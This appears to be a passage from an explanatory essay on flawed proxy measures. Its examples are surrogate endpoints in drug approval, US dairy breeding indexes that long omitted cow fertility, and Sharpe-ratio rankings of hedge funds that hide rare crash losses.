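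Estimating a trial-level correlation reliably takes many trials. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026), a review of prostate cancer drugs, reports that Germany's institute for assessing treatments considers a surrogate highly reliable if the 95% interval for this correlation lies entirely above 0.85, and invalid if the interval lies entirely below 0.70. By the usual formula for a correlation's interval, a surrogate with an observed correlation of 0.90 would need about 86 trials to count as highly reliable, and one with a correlation of 0.95 would need about 15. If few patients die in each trial, random error in the estimated effects on survival also lowers the observed correlation.

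Even a high trial-level correlation describes only the treatments that researchers have already tested. A drug that works in a new way may affect survival through a path that bypasses the surrogate, even if no earlier drug did. The review therefore recommends validating a surrogate separately for each class of drug and each stage of treatment.

### Blood pressure and the cost of waiting

Blood pressure has worked well as a surrogate for the drugs that researchers have tested thoroughly. In one large American study, people with mildly raised blood pressure followed a programme that began with diuretics, which make the body shed salt and water. Their total mortality fell by 17%. A later trial in older people confirmed that low-dose diuretics improved survival and prevented strokes and heart attacks. Fleming and DeMets accept blood pressure as a reliable surrogate for these drugs, but warn that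 it could mislead for a new type of drug with other effects.

Cholesterol had a more mixed record as a proxy for survival at the time. Across 50 trials of diets and older drugs, treatment lowered cholesterol by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, which left total mortality 1% higher. In a later Scandinavian trial, simvastatin, a newer drug, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%.

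Surrogates can also hide a benefit. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get severe infections because their white blood cells engulf bacteria but fail to kill them. Researchers planned a short trial of interferon gamma that would measure only whether the cells killed more bacteria. Before it began, they extended it to also measure infections. The drug cut serious infections by 70% with no detectable effect on bacterial killing, so the original trial would probably have led them to abandon an effective treatment.

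Trials that wait for the true outcome can be very expensive. A trial of finasteride, a drug that might prevent prostate cancer, could have needed more than 50,000 men to detect an effect on symptoms or deaths. Its designers cut this to about a third by looking for cancer in biopsies after seven years. But many cancers found by biopsy never cause illness, so the drug could reduce positive biopsies without helping anyone. CAST, by contrast, got its main result in under two years because the harm was so large.

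Delaying an effective drug also harms patients. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug based on a surrogate and ask for confirmatory trials afterwards. They estimated that early access to cancer drugs gave patients in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, 76,164 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. Medicare spent an additional $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

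### How often do approved drugs lengthen life?

Of those 90 approvals, granted between 2012 and 2020, 27 later showed longer survival in randomised trials and 30 did not. For the other 33, the effect on survival was still unknown in late 2024. The share that lengthens life could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 67%, even if every trial result is correct. However, 45% of patients received drugs with a proven survival benefit, compared with 30% of approvals.

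A drug can receive regular approval without evidence that it lengthens survival. The FDA converted 51 of the 90 accelerated approvals to regular ones, but only 25 of these had evidence of a survival benefit. *Cancer Drugs Approved Based on Surrogate Endpoint* (Zhu, Zhong and Huang, 2025) found the same pattern among drugs approved on response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink past a set threshold. Of 70 accelerated approvals that became regular ones, 14 did so on survival. The other 56 (80%) still relied on a surrogate, 34 on response rate and 22 on the time before the cancer progressed or the patient died.

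*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway*, published in January 2026, reports a more favourable result. In 15 of 23 approved uses, patients on the new drug went significantly longer before their cancer progressed or they died, and they did not do significantly worse in any of the 23. But the comparison was not randomised, and time to progression mostly measures the proxy.

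Effects on survival also tend to be smaller than effects on the proxy. *Efficacy and Safety Evidence Supporting Cancer Drug Approvals in Switzerland (2001–2020)*, a 2026 analysis of 241 trials, found that new drugs reduced the risk of progression or recurrence by 45% but the risk of death by only 24%. In trials that reported median survival, the typical gain was 2.4 months. These figures may understate the eventual benefit, because data on long-term survival were usually missing at approval.

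Regulators have nevertheless come to rely more on surrogates. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports a study of 385 US cancer drug approvals. Survival was the main endpoint for 40% of approvals in 2006–2010 and 18.7% in 2021–2025, while the share using response rate rose from 10% to 42.6%. Most of the recent approvals based on surrogates were regular ones from the start, which do not carry the accelerated pathway's requirement for a confirmatory trial.

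## Dairy breeding: forty years of selecting for milk without fertility

For decades, US breeders of Holsteins, the main dairy breed, ranked bulls largely on how much milk and fat their daughters produced. The ranking did not include how easily the daughters became pregnant, although a cow has to calve before she can start another lactation. Breeders use rankings to choose the parents of the next generation, so the effects of a flawed ranking accumulate.

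### How breeders rank bulls

Bulls give no milk, so breeders judge them by their daughters. For each trait, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimates how far a bull's daughters will be above or below a reference group. This figure is half his breeding value, or total genetic merit for the trait, because a daughter gets half her genes from him. A selection index multiplies the figure for each trait by the profit that one extra unit brings over a cow's lifetime, then adds the results.

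VanRaden and Seykora (2003), in *Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit*, work through an example for Net Merit, the main US index:

| Trait | Daughters' expected difference | Value per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | +70 pounds | $4.81 | $337 |
| Fat | +80 pounds | $2.54 | $203 |
| Productive life | +2.5 months | $26 | $65 |
| Udder shape | +1.5 points | $33 | $50 |
| Pregnancy rate | +0.3 points | $17 | $5 |
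| Six other traits | | | $51 |
| Net Merit | | | $711 |

Productive life is how long a cow stays in the herd. Pregnancy rate is the percentage of non-pregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day cycle, and one extra point means about four fewer days between calving and conception.

An index is a sum, so leaving out a trait is a clear case of Y = P + S, where S is that trait's contribution. Leaving out fertility would have lowered this bull's $711 by only $5. USDA's first index, in 1971, contained only milk and fat. USDA next added protein, then productive life and a measure of udder health in 1994, but did not add fertility until 2003.

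### Why breeders left fertility out

Records of the intervals between calvings had been available for many years, but USDA did not routinely evaluate them because their heritability was only about 4%, according to *Development of a National Genetic Evaluation for Cow Fertility* (VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues, 2004). Heritability, the share of the variation between animals that comes from inherited differences, is about 30% for milk.

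A cow gives milk every day for around ten months, so her total averages out many good and bad days. Conception is a yes-or-no event with one chance every three weeks, and a cow conceives at most once before her next calving. VanRaden and colleagues compare fertility records to tossing a coin until it comes up heads. Hot weather and the farm's management also affect whether a cow conceives.

A bull's evaluation averages over his daughters, which removes much of this noise if he has enough of them. With n daughters and one record from each, the usual formula for the reliability of his evaluation is

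reliability = n / (n + (4 − h²)/h²),

where h² is the heritability. Fifty daughters give a reliability of 80% for milk but only 34% for fertility. Reaching 80% for fertility takes about 400 daughters.

Butler and Moore (2018) explain in *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* that many breeders also expected better management to make up for any genetic decline. In *Daughter pregnancy rates can change genetic merit for fertility*, a newsletter article for Virginia farmers, Cassell (2005) admits to having ignored fertility because genes seemed to control too little of it. But heritability can be low because other causes of variation are large, even when the inherited differences are big enough to matter.

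### How selecting for milk changes fertility

If breeders choose parents on milk alone, fertility can change too. This is a correlated response, and its size per generation is

change in fertility = i × h × r × σ.

- i is the selection intensity, which is how far the chosen parents exceed the average for milk, in standard deviations.
- h is the square root of milk's heritability. It measures how accurately a cow's own yield reveals her genetic merit.
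- r is the genetic correlation between milk and fertility. It is negative if genes that raise one tend to lower the other.
- σ is the standard deviation of breeding values for fertility.

In VanRaden and Seykora's figures, milk yield has a heritability of 0.30 and a genetic correlation of −0.35 with pregnancy rate, which has a genetic standard deviation of 2.8 points. If the selection intensity is 1, pregnancy rate falls by √0.30 × 0.35 × 2.8 = 0.54 points per generation, so the average cow takes about two days longer to conceive. Farmers would hardly notice, because the time from calving to the last insemination has a standard deviation of 75 days among cows.

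The losses add up over generations, however. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* gives generation intervals of six years for bulls and four for cows before 2009, when breeders began selecting young animals by their DNA. At an average of five years per generation, forty years is eight generations. Over that period the loss comes to 4.3 points, or about 17 days, while the same selection raises milk yield by about 3,300 kg per lactation.

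The equation does not include fertility's heritability. More random variation in conception makes it harder to tell which bulls have fertile daughters, but it leaves σ unchanged. Low heritability therefore discouraged breeders from selecting for fertility without protecting fertility from the effects of selection for milk.

Weller, Gershoni and Ezra (2022), in *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production in the Age of Genomics*, give the version for an index of several traits:

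changes in all traits = i × bG / √(b′Pb).

Here b is the list of weights in the index, G is the table of genetic variances and covariances, and P is the same table for the observed traits. If all the weight is on milk, this equation reduces to the simpler one. A trait with no weight still changes if it covaries genetically with a weighted trait.

### The Holstein record and the Minnesota control line

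Between 1964 and 2004, the average yearly milk yield of US Holsteins rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg. By 2004, cows needed about 30 more days to conceive, according to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019). These trends alone do not show that breeding was responsible, because farms also changed a great deal over the same period.

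Better evidence comes from the University of Minnesota, which has kept a line of Holsteins without genetic selection since 1964. The university kept a second line under the same management but continuously selected it for high milk yield. Milk yield rose and pregnancy rate fell in the selected line, much as they did nationally, while neither changed in the unselected line.

The control line rules out any cause that would have affected both lines equally, such as worse weather, a change of feed or less skilful insemination. But conditions that suit an ordinary cow could still be inadequate for one that gives much more milk. Butler and Moore describe an apparent case of this in Ireland. As the share of Holstein genes in the national herd rose from 8% to 63% between 1990 and 2001, the share of cows that calved from their first insemination fell from 55% to 44%. North American Holsteins had been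 bred for energy-dense feed, and on grass they could not eat enough to support their milk production.

Ma and colleagues also compared the DNA of selected and unselected animals. Across about 60,000 genetic markers, the estimated effects on milk and on pregnancy rate had a correlation of −0.27. Within regions that selection had changed, the correlation was −0.30 near known fertility genes and −0.21 away from them. The difference is modest, but it fits the idea that selection for milk also made variants that reduce fertility more common. They found no variant that selection had spread to the whole population, which suggests that breeders could still reverse the decline.

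### How much of the decline was genetic?

Ma and colleagues attribute the fertility decline entirely to selection. That is reasonable for the Minnesota herd, but management on commercial farms may have changed in ways it did not at a university. VanRaden and colleagues estimated that genetic trends explained only about 40% of the national decline. Cassell put the decline at about 9 points of pregnancy rate over 40 years and attributed 5 or 6 of those points, roughly 60%, to genetics.

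Later USDA figures support a genetic loss of about the size Cassell gave. In *Response to alternative genetic-economic indices for Holsteins across 2 generations*, by Norman, Wright and Miller, the average breeding value for pregnancy rate fell by 6.1 points, or about 24 days, between cows born in 1971 and those born in 2002. Part of the disagreement over the genetic share may come from revised evaluations. VanRaden's 2004 review, *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*, put the genetic loss during the 1990s at 1.0 point, whereas Norman and colleagues' figures give 1.6.

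A loss of 6.1 points is more than twice the standard deviation of breeding values. If those values were normally distributed, the average cow born in 2002 had lower genetic merit for fertility than about 98% of cows born in 1971.

Genetic and observed fertility can also move in opposite directions. Israel measures fertility as 100 divided by the number of inseminations a cow needs to conceive. Weller and colleagues found that this figure fell from 55.6 for cows born in 1983 to 46.5 for those born in 2018, although average genetic merit for it rose by 1.8 points over almost the same period. Anyone with only the observed figures would have concluded that breeding had made fertility worse.

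### Did the omission make cows less profitable?

Selecting for yield still raised profit considerably. In Norman and colleagues' figures, breeding values rose by 66 kg for protein and 87 kg for fat between cows born in 1971 and those born in 2002. At VanRaden and Seykora's values, those gains were worth about $1,190 over a cow's lifetime, while the 6.1-point drop in pregnancy rate cost about $100.

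This comparison understates the cost of infertility. The value of $17 per point covers extra inseminations, labour and badly timed lactations, but not the early sale of cows that fail to conceive, which the index counts under productive life. The value is also the same for every point, though a farm that needs all its cows to calve in spring could lose much more. Even so, infertility would have to cost several times as much to cancel the gain in yield. The better objection to the old indexes is that breeders could have had most of the extra milk without losing so much fertility.

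Cows with similar genetic merit for milk can still differ widely in genetic merit for fertility. The genetic correlation between the two traits is −0.35, and its square is 0.12, so about 88% of the genetic variation in fertility is unrelated to milk. Researchers at Moorepark in Ireland assembled two groups of cows with similar genetic merit for milk but good or poor merit for fertility. Butler and Moore report that the groups gave similar amounts of milk. In the low-fertility group, 36% of the fertile periods that the researchers recorded either had no visible signs or ended without ovulation, compared with 2% in the other group.

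### Adding fertility to the index in 2003

USDA published its first national fertility evaluations in February 2003 and added them to Net Merit that August, giving them 7% of the emphasis. A trait's emphasis is its economic value multiplied by its genetic standard deviation, as a share of the total for all traits. Fat and protein together still had 55%. The revision also added two measures of calving difficulty, with about 2% each.

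For bulls that already had daughters in milk, the new formula had a correlation of 0.98 with the old one, though USDA's later history of the index gives 0.970. At 0.98, the two formulas rank about 94% of pairs of bulls in the same order. VanRaden expected the revision to increase genetic progress by 2%, adding $5 million a year to its national value of about $250 million.

The effect on fertility was proportionally much larger. Among recent bulls, pregnancy rate had a correlation of 0.00 with the old index and 0.15 with the new one. If a trait is uncorrelated with the old index, and the two indexes have a correlation of c, the trait's correlation with the new index can be as high as √(1 − c²), which is 0.20 when c = 0.98. Two indexes can therefore rank bulls very similarly and still have quite different effects on a single trait.

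VanRaden and Seykora expected selection to raise the index by 0.34 standard deviations a year, or 3.4 in a decade. Multiplying this by the correlation of 0.15, and by a standard deviation of about 1 point for bulls' pregnancy-rate evaluations, gives a gain of about 0.5 points in what bulls pass on. Breeding values change by twice as much, so the expected gain was 1.0 point per decade, or four fewer days to conceive, compared with no expected change under the old index.

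The old index's effect on pregnancy rate was zero rather than negative because the index already included productive life, which has a genetic correlation of 0.59 with pregnancy rate. Farmers often sell cows that fail to conceive, so selecting for long-lived cows also selects for fertile ones. In the 2000 index, this roughly offset the decline caused by selecting for milk, fat and protein. Bjelland, Crowley and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a health subindex for genetic selection of bulls and cows*, note that some countries likewise relied on health's correlation with longevity or body shape and only recently began selecting for health directly.

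The correlation of 0.98 therefore describes only the last step in correcting the index. The 1994 revision, which added productive life to the index, had a correlation of 0.888 with the previous version.

### What happened to fertility afterwards

According to Norman and colleagues' yearly figures, genetic merit for pregnancy rate fell by an average of 0.22 points a year for cows born between 1971 and 1994, and by 0.12 a year from 1994 to 2002. It then rose by 0.09 a year until 2006, close to the expected rate of 0.10.

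The timing suggests that the 2003 revision was not the only cause. With a nine-month pregnancy, calves conceived after August 2003 were born from about May 2004. But the improvement began with cows born in 2003, and breeders had chosen their parents before fertility entered the index. The weight on productive life since 1994 is a likely reason, although breeders might also have begun to favour fertile families on their own initiative.

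Observed pregnancy rates have risen faster than genetic merit since 2000, according to *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds*, so part of the rise is due to management. Many farms now use hormone treatments to inseminate cows at a set time without detecting when they are fertile. Genes still matter under this kind of management. In a study of herds that used the same breeding programme for all their cows, first-time mothers in the top quarter for genetic merit became pregnant after 165 days, compared with 195 days in the bottom quarter.

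### Testing the old indexes on the same cows

Norman and colleagues also compared four versions of the index directly. They scored 106,471 bulls on each version, using evaluations from 2008, and divided the bulls into fifths by score. They then compared cows whose father and mother's father both ranked high with cows for which both ranked low, adjusting for herd and year of birth. The records for most traits came from nearly 1.8 million cows born between 1993 and 1999. The table shows the difference between the high and low groups.

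| Index | Milk (kg) | Productive life (months) | Pregnancy rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971: milk and fat | +1,366 | +2.2 | −1.7 |
| 1977: adds protein | +1,127 | +2.1 | −1.4 |
| 1994: adds productive life and udder health | +755 | +5.8 | +0.1 |
| 2006: includes fertility, calving and body shape | +219 | +6.3 | +1.2 |

The 1994 index contained no fertility measure, but its highly ranked families were no less fertile than the others. This supports the view that selection for productive life was already protecting fertility. The 2006 index produced a much smaller advantage in milk volume. Fertility was only part of the reason, since the index also included several other new traits and put no direct weight on volume.

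The gain of 1.2 points may be slightly too high. The bulls' 2008 fertility evaluations probably drew on many of the same daughters' records, so a bull whose daughters happened to conceive quickly would look good on both sides of the comparison. This is less of a concern for the loss of 1.7 points under the 1971 index, which did not use fertility records.

### The Norwegian Red

Norway included fertility in its index from 1972, three decades before the United States. Its first measure was the share of young females that did not need a second insemination within 56 days. Butler and Moore report that while fertility declined globally between 1985 and 2005, it stayed roughly constant in the Norwegian Red, the country's main dairy breed. This held for repeat inseminations, the interval between calvings and the number of cows that farmers removed for infertility.

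The comparison is weaker evidence than the Minnesota herd, because Norwegian Reds differ from Holsteins in their ancestry, feed and management as well as in the index. But it shows that a national breeding programme could include a trait with very low heritability early on, before any decline was obvious, and keep it stable.

### Fertility in the latest Net Merit

Pregnancy rate's share of the emphasis rose from 7% in 2003 to 11% in 2010, but is about 3% in the 2025 revision. USDA (2026) now also gives separate weights to the success of inseminations in cows and in heifers (females that have not yet calved), and the three traits together have between 5% and 6% of the emphasis. USDA lowered the value of pregnancy rate from $17 to $6 a point, partly because, with timed insemination, the wait before pregnancy may now reflect a farmer's schedule more than a cow's fertility.

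USDA expects pregnancy rate to fall slightly again, by 0.2 points per decade, which is equivalent to less than one day. It expects conception rates per insemination to rise by about 2 points over the decade in both cows and heifers. Selection used to leave out fertility, but USDA has now estimated the loss and judged that gains elsewhere are worth more. For herds that graze and need to calve in one season, it publishes a separate index with more weight on fertility, under which pregnancy rate should rise slightly.

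*Introducing Net Merit 2025* (2025), a guide from the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, advises farmers to look at these expected trends instead of individual weights. This advice matters more now that breeders select young animals by their DNA, because the generation interval has fallen to about three years and the same loss per generation would accumulate almost twice as fast as it did before 2009.

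Net Merit still leaves out anything that does not affect a farm's profit. USDA notes that animal welfare may be a goal of society but has no monetary value in the index. Breeding for Net Merit will improve welfare only as far as welfare is correlated with traits the index values, such as disease resistance and survival on the farm.

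## Investment funds: ranking by Sharpe ratio when crashes are rare

Dairy breeders had records of fertility for many years before they used them. Investors choosing between funds often have no record of the rare event at all, because the market has not crashed since the funds opened. They rank the funds by past performance anyway, often with the Sharpe ratio, which William Sharpe introduced in 1966 for judging the managers of mutual funds:

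Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of returns.

The risk-free rate is what an investor could earn on cash or short-term government debt. Analysts usually multiply a monthly ratio by √12 to express it per year. If cash earns 0.3% a month, a fund that averages 0.8% with a standard deviation of 3% has an annual ratio of 0.58. Managers can't raise the ratio just by borrowing to make bigger bets, since doubling every position doubles both the excess return and the standard deviation.

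### Selling insurance against a crash

A put option pays its buyer if a share or an index is below an agreed level, the strike price, on a set date. It works as insurance for someone who owns shares, with the seller as the insurer.

Econbrowser, an economics blog, gives an example from when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, stood at about 1,250. For about $750, an investor could buy a put that paid $100 for every point the index was below 1,150 on a date the following March. If the index stayed above 1,150, the seller kept the $750. If it fell by a fifth, to 1,000, the seller owed $15,000, or 20 times what the buyer had paid.

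Suppose a fund that sells this kind of insurance gains 2% in 97 months out of 100 and loses 70% in the other three. Its expected return is 0.97 × 2% − 0.03 × 70% = −0.16% a month. But the fund has about a one in three chance (0.97³⁶) of going three years without a crash. The table assumes that ordinary months vary around 2% with a standard deviation of 1%, and that cash earns 0.3%.

| | Average monthly return | Standard deviation | Annual Sharpe ratio |
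|---|---|---|---|
| Three years, no crash | 2.0% | 1.0% | 5.9 |
| Three years, one crash | 0.0% | 11.9% | −0.09 |
| Long-run expectation | −0.16% | 12.3% | −0.13 |

In a crash month, the fund loses 70% instead of gaining 2%, a difference of 72 percentage points. The omitted component therefore costs an average of 2.16% a month, slightly more than the 2% the fund gains in an ordinary month. Investors double their money in three years without a crash, but a single crash at any point in those three years leaves them 40% below where they started.

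If investors rank 100 of these funds alongside 100 ordinary funds with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.58, about 33 of the insurance sellers will have no crash in their records. Those funds will almost certainly take the top 33 places, even though their expected return next month is still −0.16%.

An investor who waits for more data would need 99 months of returns to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. Measuring how often crashes happen takes much longer. In an example from *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001), an event has a true probability of 5% a year, and estimating that probability with a standard error of one percentage point would take 475 years of data.

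### Capital Decimation Partners

Lo, a finance professor at MIT, created an imaginary hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners to show how good such a record can look. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment pools that can borrow, bet on falling prices and trade options. Lo calculated the fund's returns from real market prices between January 1992 and December 1999.

The fund starts with $10 million. Each month, it sells puts on the S&P 500 that expire within three months and have strike prices about 7% below the index. It sells as many as its collateral allows, so it sells more as its capital grows.

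| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Final value of $1 | $27.21 | $3.67 |

The fund made money in every calendar year. A reader of the Econbrowser post found that Lo's list of trades for 1992 overstates the year's profit by about $755,000, mostly because it includes part of one gain twice. Correcting this lowers the first year's return from 46.9% to about 39%, which does not affect the argument.

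The fund lost 32% in August and September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, while the index lost 14%. But it recovered the whole loss in the next two months and finished the year up 87%, so an investor could have taken the episode as evidence that the fund survives crises.

The fund's first trade shows the risk better. With the S&P 500 at 387, the fund sold 2,300 puts with a strike price of 360 and received $1.06 million. If the index had been 20% lower when the puts expired, the fund would have owed $11.6 million, more than its capital and the premium combined. The index had fallen 20% in a single day in October 1987, about four years earlier.

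Selling puts is not necessarily a bad investment. Buyers may pay more than the expected payout, as people do for home insurance. Econbrowser accepts that some strategies of this kind might beat the market in the long run, at much higher risk. Lo similarly notes that companies that insure against catastrophes take the same kind of risk, but they know the likely losses and hold reserves to cover them. An investor who has only the fund's returns cannot work out the likely losses or how much to hold in reserve.

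### Crash exposure in real hedge funds

Some real hedge funds have behaved as if they had sold puts, even when that was not their stated strategy. Lo measured how hedge fund indexes responded to the S&P 500 between January 1996 and November 1999, treating months when the market rose and months when it fell separately. For funds investing in the shares of developing countries, each 1% rise in the market went with an extra return of only 0.16%, but each 1% fall went with a loss of 1.49%. An investor who saw only the rising months would have thought these funds barely moved with the American market.

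Funds that looked for mispriced options had a correlation of −0.16 with the S&P 500 over the whole period, so they seemed to offer protection against a fall. But in months when the market fell, each 1% drop was associated with a 0.33% loss for these funds. These estimates come from only 47 months, including the 1998 crisis, and may depend heavily on it. They are better evidence that ordinary correlations can mislead than of how much these funds would lose in another crash.

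*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) cites similar evidence about merger arbitrage, which means betting that announced takeovers will go through. An earlier study had found that the strategy's returns resembled those from selling options. The paper also describes Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted in 1998 of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account, the fund had sold puts on American share indexes and promised 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the underlying shares fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

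Holding several such funds may not protect an investor from a crash. Lo gives a model in which two funds' returns are unrelated in ordinary periods, but a catastrophe hits both funds in one period in a thousand. If the variance of the catastrophe's effect is ten times each fund's ordinary variance, the returns have a correlation of 0.91 in a catastrophe but only 0.01 over all periods. An investor who relies on the overall correlation will expect each fund to cushion losses in the other.

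### Do other measures rank funds differently?

The Sharpe ratio treats unusually large gains as just as risky as unusually large losses, so researchers have proposed many alternatives that focus on losses. The Sortino ratio, for example, divides by the variation in returns below a target. Eling and Schuhmacher's *Does the Choice of Performance Measure Influence the Evaluation of Hedge Funds* (2007) compared the Sharpe ratio with 12 other measures on 2,763 hedge funds and found an average rank correlation of 0.97. Eling's *Does the Measure Matter in the Mutual Fund Industry* repeated the comparison on 38,954 funds in seven asset classes and concluded that the Sharpe ratio is generally adequate.

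*The Choice of Performance Measure Does Influence the Evaluation of Hedge Funds* (Zakamulin, 2010) disputes this interpretation of the high correlations. Its argument concerns skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is and is negative when large losses are more common than equally large gains. Adcock, Areal and colleagues (2010), in a paper on British investment trusts, summarise the argument as saying that measures can produce the same ranking when all the funds depart from the normal curve in the same way. The measures agree less with the Sharpe ratio as skewness grows in either direction.

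Suppose an investor is moderately risk-averse, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 3. For a fund with a monthly standard deviation of 3%, a skewness of −2 is about as bad for this investor as losing 0.01% of return a month, so it will rarely change the fund's rank. The insurance seller in the example above has a standard deviation of 12.3% and a skewness of about −5.5, and that skewness is as bad as losing more than 2% a month. Most funds would therefore keep roughly the same rank under either kind of measure, but a fund with a large, visible crash would not.

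Adcock and colleagues report a 2003 study of shares in financial companies and small British firms, in which rank correlations between performance measures reached 80% for symmetric returns but fell below 5% in some cases for skewed ones. In their own data on the trusts, the measures agreed more than the researchers had expected. The measures agreed much less in simulated returns that varied more in skewness and in the frequency of extreme values.

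Two rankings with a correlation of 0.97 can also disagree in important ways. If they differ by many small shifts, a typical fund among 2,763 moves about 195 places, and about 45 of the top 276 funds drop out of the top tenth. The correlation would be the same if the two measures agreed on nearly every fund but one of them moved 14 funds from the top of the list to the bottom. The average correlation does not distinguish these cases, though the difference would matter a great deal to an investor who holds one of the 14. *Assessing Hedge Fund Performance* compared ten measures on 149 hedge funds and found many significant changes in rank despite strong positive correlations.

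Both sides' correlations compare one proxy with another, and all the proxies are calculated from the same past returns, so the correlations don't show whether any measure can identify a fund that is going to crash. Before its first crash, the insurance seller has small losses as well as a small standard deviation, so it ranks near the top on the Sortino ratio too. Measures that penalise skewness, such as the adjusted Sharpe ratio that Koekebakker and Zakamouline propose, can only penalise a fund that has already had at least one bad month.

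Hedge-fund databases can make Sharpe ratio rankings more misleading by dropping funds that have closed. Lo (2005), in *The Dynamics of the Hedge Fund Industry*, cites an estimate that surviving funds outperformed the others by about 2.1 percentage points a year. If the databases leave out funds that closed after a crash, analysts can't use those funds to check which measures had given a warning.

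### The strategy that maximises the Sharpe ratio

Goetzmann and colleagues asked what a manager with no skill should do to get the highest expected Sharpe ratio. They first consider the opposite case, an imaginary analyst who always picks the better half of the companies in each industry. Betting on those companies and against the rest would have made money every year from 1981 to 1999, with an average return of about 64% in a typical industry. But the size of the gains varies from year to year, so the strategy's Sharpe ratio is only 4.26 even when the bets are spread across all the industries, compared with 5.9 for the insurance seller's clean record.

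A manager can therefore raise the ratio by giving up the largest gains, for example by selling call options, which pay the buyer if the index rises above a set level. The manager can also sell put options, which adds income in ordinary years and losses in a crash.

The best combination depends on the market price of each outcome compared with its probability. Suppose cash earns nothing and the coming year has three possible outcomes:

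| Outcome | Probability, p | Price of a contract paying $1, q | Index return | Return of best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 5% | $0.10 | −30% | −37.5% |
| Ordinary year | 75% | $0.75 | 0% | +2.5% |
| Boom | 20% | $0.15 | +20% | +12.5% |

Insurance against a crash costs twice its expected payout, while a claim on a boom costs less than its expected payout. Goetzmann and colleagues show that the best strategy's return in each outcome is

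m + (m/S²) × (1 − q/p), where S² = Σ(q²/p) − 1.

Here m is the average return the manager chooses, and S is the highest attainable Sharpe ratio. In the example, S² is 0.0625, so S is 0.25. With the index's average return of 2.5%, m/S² is 40%, which gives the last column of the table.

In the formula, the ratio q/p cannot fall below zero, so no gain can exceed m + m/S², and the right tail of the return distribution is cut off. Losses grow in proportion to q/p, which can be very large for the outcomes people most want to insure against, so the left tail is fat.

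The true improvement is small because the index already has a ratio of 0.23. In a more realistic calculation, with an expected return of 15%, a volatility of 15% and cash earning 5%, Goetzmann and colleagues find that the ratio can rise from 0.631 to at most 0.748. A manager who holds the index and sells only one kind of put and one kind of call can reach 0.743.

The strategy's improvement over the index looks much larger in a record without a crash. In the three-outcome example, the expected Sharpe ratio in such a record is about 0.52 for the index and 1.13 for the strategy. Most of this apparent advantage comes from the missing crash, and very little comes from a better trade-off between risk and return.

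Measuring performance against a benchmark does not remove the incentive. The usual measure is alpha, the return that remains after allowing for how much the fund moves with its benchmark. According to Guasoni et al. (2011), the strategy that maximises alpha for a given risk also holds the benchmark and sells options on it.

Fees can add to the problem. Suppose the insurance seller's manager takes a fifth of each year's profit and bears none of the losses. The first year has a 69% chance of passing without a crash, in which case the fund grows by 27% and the manager receives about 5.4% of the original capital. The expected fee is about 3.7% of the capital, even though investors should expect to lose 1.9% before paying it.

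Managers can also raise their Sharpe ratio without any new information about the market, by changing their risk partway through the measurement period. Goetzmann and colleagues use the record so far to calculate which average return above cash a manager should target for the rest of the period to maximize the ratio for the whole period. Suppose a manager's returns have had a standard deviation of 15%, and the best available strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6. If the manager has averaged 14% above cash so far, the best target is only 8%, which protects the record. If the manager has averaged 2%, the best target is about 30%, which requires taking much more risk.

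### A manipulation-proof measure

Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch proposed a replacement in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2007). Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, sets out its requirements. The measure must give each fund a single score that does not depend on the fund's size, and it must be consistent with how prices form in financial markets. Managers without superior information must not be able to raise their expected score by departing from the benchmark, while those who have such information must be able to. The formula is

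Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln[(1/T) × Σ((1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ))^(1 − ρ)].

T is the number of periods, Δt is the length of each in years, rₜ is the fund's return and fₜ is the risk-free rate. The coefficient ρ sets how strongly the measure penalises risk, and researchers usually set it between 2 and 4. The score is a risk-adjusted annual return above cash.

With ρ = 3 and cash earning nothing, each month adds 1/(1 + r)² to the sum, and a larger sum means a lower score. A month with no gain or loss adds 1, a gain of 2% adds 0.96 and a loss of 70% adds 11. Large losses therefore lower the score far more than steady gains raise it. Each month enters the sum separately, so managers have no reason to change their risk just because the year has started well or badly.

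The measure corrects the ranking in the three-outcome example, but only if the data include crashes as often as they really occur:

| | Sharpe ratio, all outcomes | Sharpe ratio, no crash | Θ, all outcomes | Θ, no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.46% | 3.3% |
| Option strategy | 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.01% | 4.3% |

Without a crash in the data, the manipulation-proof measure also ranks the option strategy first. A manager cannot raise the expected score by selling crash insurance, because the expectation includes the possibility of a crash. But the investor has only one track record, and the score calculated from it includes only losses that have already happened.

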